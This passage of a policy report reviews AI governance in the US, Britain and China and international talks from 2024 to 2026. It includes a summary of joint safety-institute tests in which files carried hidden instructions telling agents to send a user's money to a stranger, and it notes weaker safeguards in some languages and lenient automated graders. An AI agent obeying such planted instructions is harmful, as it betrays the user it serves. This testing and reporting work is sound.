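| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet federal standards |
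| Notable addition | A category of risk for AI that improves itself | A full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions against others; limits on the pace of development |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. But the Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

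FRONTIER has changed the most. When six members of both parties introduced it in July, Representative Jay Obernolte's office presented it as part of the wider Great American AI Act. The June draft of that act would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that clause would make it do more harm than good. The version of FRONTIER that Trahan released in November sets a federal minimum, which states may exceed. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

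None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which the president tried to eliminate by executive order a year earlier. None is close to passing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a vote more likely, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Britain's delayed bill

The British government answered the consultation on its white paper on 6 February 2024. It kept the five principles and left existing regulators to apply them, gave those regulators £10 million to build expertise, and asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It now conceded that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding requirements eventually, but it wanted to understand the risks better first.

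Labour promised to act sooner, and its manifesto for the 2024 election proposed binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

The government then turned to growth. In January 2025 it backed an action plan of 50 recommendations on computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. In June the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the frontier bill by at least a year and now wanted a broader one that would also cover copyright, over which they had been in dispute with musicians and authors. By the end of 2025 they had not published a draft.

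Parliament did change one rule that affects people like the rejected job applicant in the white paper's example. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies leave a wider range of significant decisions entirely to software. In return, they must tell the person about the decision, let her contest it and bring in a human if she asks, which gives her a clearer procedure for complaining. These rules apply regardless of the underlying model's capabilities.

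In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In 2023 it had planned to test for bias and misinformation, so the change was a setback for its critics from the Bletchley summit.

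The institute still has no legal right to see a model, though developers do cooperate. Anthropic named it among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the hold on Fable showed that the institute's access also depends on the US government, a dependence nobody at Bletchley had discussed. An order barring every foreign national from a model would, by its terms, also bar British government testers. Even if a British statute required developers to give access as a condition of selling in the United Kingdom, the United States could still forbid it.

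### China's binding rules and its advice

China's labelling rules are the clearest example of a vague duty being made specific. The Interim Measures of 2023 required providers to label images and video. In March 2025, four agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September and also cover text and sound.

Suppose someone uses an app to make a video of a flood that never happened, and posts it. The app must put a visible mark on the video. It must also record in the metadata, the hidden data that travels with a file, that AI made the video, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number. The platform must then check the upload. If it finds the metadata, it labels the video as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that they used AI, it labels the video as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only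 detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected of being AI-generated. A compulsory national standard sets details such as the size of the lettering on a picture.

The Hiroshima code leaves such details to the developer. The Chinese rules make an exception for users who ask for a file without the visible mark and accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. People who intend to deceive will presumably use software that does not comply with the rules.

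In October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, add the law's first mention of AI. The new article mostly commits the state to supporting research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring, so a company could not easily violate it. The increased fines elsewhere in the law, up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches of network security, constrain companies more. A general AI law looks further away than in 2023. The State Council listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025.

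China addresses frontier risks mainly in guidance. TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version raised the possibility that AI could one day escape human control. The second discusses this at much greater length and makes preventing it one of its principles. It also warns that models could spread knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that flaws in a published model pass to everything built on it. It proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

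The framework brings Chinese official language much closer to the Bletchley Declaration, but it is advisory and sets no pass rate or penalty. By contrast, a chatbot that fails tests on political content may never reach the public. Companies therefore have more reason to spend their testing budgets on political content than on following the framework.

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, interrupt sessions longer than two hours, and have a person take over if a user speaks of suicide. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters.

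According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not using a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

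The Chinese draft is therefore more precise and more permissive on the question that troubled American lawyers in June. Under the draft, a foreigner who sends a prompt to a Chinese model over the internet has not received an export.

| Chinese text | Status |
|---|---|
| Labelling measures and their national standard, 2025 | Binding |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Binding, though the AI article mainly commits the state |
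| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Advisory |
| Measures on human-like chatbots, draft of December 2025 | Binding once adopted |
| Export controls on 23 technologies, draft of October 2026 | Binding once adopted; registration in the meantime |

### Whether the gaps of 2023 narrowed

The United States deregulated in 2025, then intervened in 2026 more abruptly than any other government had. Britain's written policy hardly changed, but its institute dropped some subjects and studied others in more depth. China steadily tightened its rules and was the only one of the three to put most of its changes into binding national rules.

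The American, British and Chinese lists of dangers became more alike. American and British officials dropped bias from the work of their institutes and kept cyberattacks and weapons, while Chinese officials added weapons and loss of control to their guidance. But the methods for deciding which models deserve attention diverged. In 2023 the American and European thresholds were both public and both measured in computing operations. In 2026 the US federal threshold is a secret score, California still uses 10^26 operations, and neither Britain nor China has a compute threshold.

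The case of a model that can give a novice real help with a pathogen, but is used only by its developer's own engineers, shows how much the rules changed. In 2023 no American, British or Chinese rule obliged the developer to tell the government unless the training run exceeded 10^26 operations, in which case a US federal duty applied. In December 2026 a large Californian developer above the same threshold must address the danger in the summary it sends to the state's emergency office. Order 14409 does not apply, because the danger is biological. Britain's institute would learn of the danger if the developer chose to share the model, and in China the developer would have TC260's advice to consider. California's law is the only one that requires the developer to tell anyone outside the company, and SB 53 gives no official the power to order the developer to stop using the model.

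## International talks after Bletchley, 2024 to 2026

Governments still use different triggers to decide which models deserve attention, so common tests would have to come from international agreements. At Bletchley in November 2023, ten countries and the EU promised to work towards shared testing methods. Governments met often over the next three years, in groups of very different sizes, but no group that included both the United States and China agreed on how to test a model.

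### The network of AI safety institutes

In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the government bodies that test advanced models. The group that discussed testing at Bletchley was almost the same, but it included Germany and Italy instead of Kenya, and China was in neither group. In the network's *Mission Statement*, the heads of the institutes promised to work towards technical alignment on research, testing and guidance.

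Members have published three joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which compared safeguards across languages. Singapore's institute put about 700 prompts in ten languages to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, and staff at the participating institutes judged the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though within roughly 10–15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, among others, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. Both models were well behind the most advanced ones by the time the report appeared.

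The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which two agents attempted in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

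The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. These figures are hard to interpret. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some cases, if it could not use the tools, so the pass rate partly measures competence. With 156 tasks, the 46% rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, and each agent attempted each task only once.

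The more useful result was that automated graders were not good enough to work alone. Two other models graded the agents' work, and people checked it. One model disagreed with the human graders on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient. An institute would need automated graders to repeat such tests on every new model.

Seah and colleagues treat the scores as less important than such lessons about method, and the network set no pass mark. China's standards committee TC260 requires a 90% pass rate, but on quite different questions.

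The exercises also showed who could run a test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control of the computers, money and model access it needs. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. A country in that position would struggle to check a result it doubted. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, but others had designed them. The United States, home to most frontier developers, is not among the participants listed for the second or third exercise.

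In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) links the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

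The network then turned to written guidance. In February 2026 it published areas of consensus and open questions on automated testing, and later that year, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, it completed its first guide to best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists the guide's subjects, including how to choose a benchmark, which settings and scoring rules to use, and how to get a model's best performance.

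Such details can decide a result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. One who allows ten independent attempts has a

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

chance of seeing at least one success. Two governments that had agreed on a danger threshold could still disagree about whether this model had crossed it. The guide addresses that problem, but evaluators do not have to follow it, and it does not set the threshold.

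China is unlikely to join the network soon. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government says its aims in the network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter "authoritarian influence".

### More signatures in Paris and New Delhi

The summits that followed Bletchley drew more countries. The Seoul summit, in May 2024, is best known for AI companies' promise to publish safety frameworks. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, India and France, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A year later, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. These counts come from *Global AI governance at a crossroads*,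 by the economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar.

As the declarations gained signatories, their focus changed. The Bletchley Declaration focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. By Nawar's account, the Paris statement emphasised inclusion, sustainability and the digital divide, and the New Delhi declaration emphasised digital infrastructure and social inclusion. The American and British governments complained that the Paris text lacked operational clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. The complaint was fair, but the United States later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was no more binding.

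Nawar attributes the American change of mind to concerns about sovereignty. In his view, Washington thought the Paris text might lead to supranational limits on its freedom to regulate, whereas the New Delhi text was clearly voluntary. This is plausible, but the Paris statement wasn't binding either, so the two texts differed at most in what they seemed likely to lead to.

The choice of host probably had more to do with the loss of content than China's participation did, because China had endorsed the Bletchley text with its warnings of catastrophe. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) criticises the summits for depending on agendas set by each host and on a temporary secretariat. France used its summit to seek investment in European computing, and India's produced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure. Countries that buy AI rather than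 build it also gained something from the change, since access and infrastructure affect them more immediately than rules for a few foreign laboratories.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former US official Ryan Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round never took place after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

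Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to talk, but its statement did not mention a protocol.

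Non-state actors are a sensible place to start, because focusing on them does not require either government to limit its own military or its companies' progress. But Bessent also said the United States would put its own practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", and China could hardly accept a protocol on those terms.

There was little follow-up at first. In mid-June, The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reported that few details had emerged. Hass thought the two leaders had raised expectations of some progress by their next meeting, planned for Washington in September. He expected cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be the most pressing subject, and advised officials to agree on the agenda before they met.

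### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Three days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, with no exception for allies. The leaders therefore spent much of their discussion of AI on who could use American models.

President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos, which European governments could use to find flaws in their energy, water and health networks. The compromise was a scheme for "trusted partners". According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, selected states or companies would get access if they accepted conditions on use and oversight that satisfied the United States. Trump's June order had used "trusted partners" for organisations such as banks, but at Evian the term could apply to countries.

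The scheme was still an idea when the summit ended, but it could give the United States a strong means of enforcement. A government that broke the conditions could lose access to the best models, a more painful consequence than that of breaching the Hiroshima code. But the United States would set the conditions and could change them without asking its partners. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, finds that other G7 members responded by seeking American cooperation while also investing in their own technology.

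The leaders also agreed in general terms to share data and "impartial evaluations" and to develop common standards for assessing models. They asked an existing group of cyber experts to exchange more information about frontier models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, although G7 ministers had welcomed its new questionnaire only weeks before.

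On 25 and 26 June the United States hosted a larger gathering in Washington under Pax Silica, its partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement supporting AI-led growth. Participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, said many of the partners wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

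### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 17 June 2026, as the Evian summit closed, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join. A month later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which is likely to have its headquarters in the city.

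China offered these countries help in building their own AI, in contrast to a group of countries that sold access only to chosen allies. The offer was concrete because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and run. A ministry in a poor country could use one without permission from the US government or a paid subscription.

The new organisation itself had produced less, and had announced no common test for frontier models. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They thought China helped other countries mainly through its published models, which did not need a treaty. Separately, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative in Geneva that July to pool evaluation tools and benchmarks across countries.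 If its members ever agree on how to use them, two rival sets of test methods could emerge.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United States and China took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could attend, along with companies, academics and civil society. In more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth.

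A separate 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the dialogue. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The panel made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its evidence.

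The panel gives governments that cannot run their own tests a common account of the risks. But the dialogue produced no rules, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

On 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal by the leaders of more than 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that they called for safety tests before deployment and independent evaluations, and proposed examining an international oversight mechanism that could set common standards. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed the appeal when it was launched.

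### The G7 ministers' statement of October 2026

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on AI security. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the statement names cyberattacks, unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse in developing chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures for developers to take at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. They saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

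The ministers preferred to use existing bodies. The statement mentions the institutes' network, international and European standards organisations, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The only new body proposed was a high-level group to connect the G7's separate discussions on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, and it remained only an option.

A chair's statement is a weak form of agreement because the host summarises the discussion and the other participants do not sign it. This one has value because the United States attended and the discussion again covered the dangers raised at Bletchley.

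### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Macron went further on 9 November, when about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers met in Paris and by video. Their declaration contains three groups of commitments, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full.

The first is about testing. Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. If they do this, a Norwegian official could compare two companies' results without working out how each had tested its model. The declaration sets no deadline for the framework or the repository.

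The second group concerns responsibility. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation where "appropriate". They will also build ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use. The wording on internal use goes further than most earlier texts. If a company found that a model used only by its own engineers could help a novice with a pathogen, it would at least need a working way to stop the model. But the declaration does not specify how dangerous a model must be before the company has to shut it down.

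Under the third group, signatories will share information about serious incidents and work towards a common way of classifying them. Governments will provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise adds little in a country without such standards, and the United States has no binding federal ones for frontier models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

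The list of signatory countries grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations, and remains open to further endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list, leaving nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

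Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both this declaration and Trump's September accord. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China.

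### Small groups or a place for China

None of these talks set a result that a model must achieve, and none created a penalty.

| Agreement or body | United States | China | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network, from November 2024 | Member | Not a member | Practices: joint tests and a guide for evaluators |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Words |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Words |
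| Trump–Xi meeting, May 2026 | Took part | Took part | Words: an agreement to talk |
| G7 summit at Evian, June 2026 | Member | Not a member | Words, and a proposed practice on access |
| UN dialogue and panel, July 2026 | Took part | Took part | Words, with a scientific report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Did not sign | Founder | Words, and an agreement to set up the body |
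| G7 ministers' statement, October 2026 | Took part | Not a member | Words |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Promised practices |

The institutes' network is good evidence that small groups are useful. Its ten members could discuss how to translate a software tool into Telugu or when to count an agent's half-finished fraud as a failure, which 193 governments would not have time to do in a meeting. Small groups can also handle secrets more safely. In an article for the network, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for data on weapons and cyberattacks.

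A small group can still have little effect if it lacks the countries with most of the computing power. The UN panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The countries that signed the Paris declaration therefore have at most about 10% between them. American companies also signed, which partly makes up for this, but a company can withdraw its support, and the US government showed in June that it could cut off foreign access to a model whatever the developer had promised.

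Leaving out China is a particular problem for models that people can download. If a Chinese company publishes a model that helps criminals break into banks, tests at American companies will not protect those banks. China would be exposed to the same criminals, so both governments have an interest in an early warning. The technology policy expert David Edelman, speaking with Hass, compared the situation to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over shared dangers without trusting each other.

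The usual objection to including China is that it would gain access to sensitive tests and give little in return. That is a good reason to keep China out of a laboratory where officials measure how well a model can attack a power grid, but a weaker reason to avoid agreeing on what counts as a serious incident or whom to call when one happens. Participants in the July discussion suggested similarly narrow subjects for American and Chinese officials, including how to respond when a downloadable model causes harm. Velasco and colleagues propose a similar division for the summits, with a separate track for frontier AI so that wider participation does not displace the technical work.

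The two governments can set up a telephone line for incidents without trusting each other's tests. A common limit on dangerous capabilities would be much harder, because each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.
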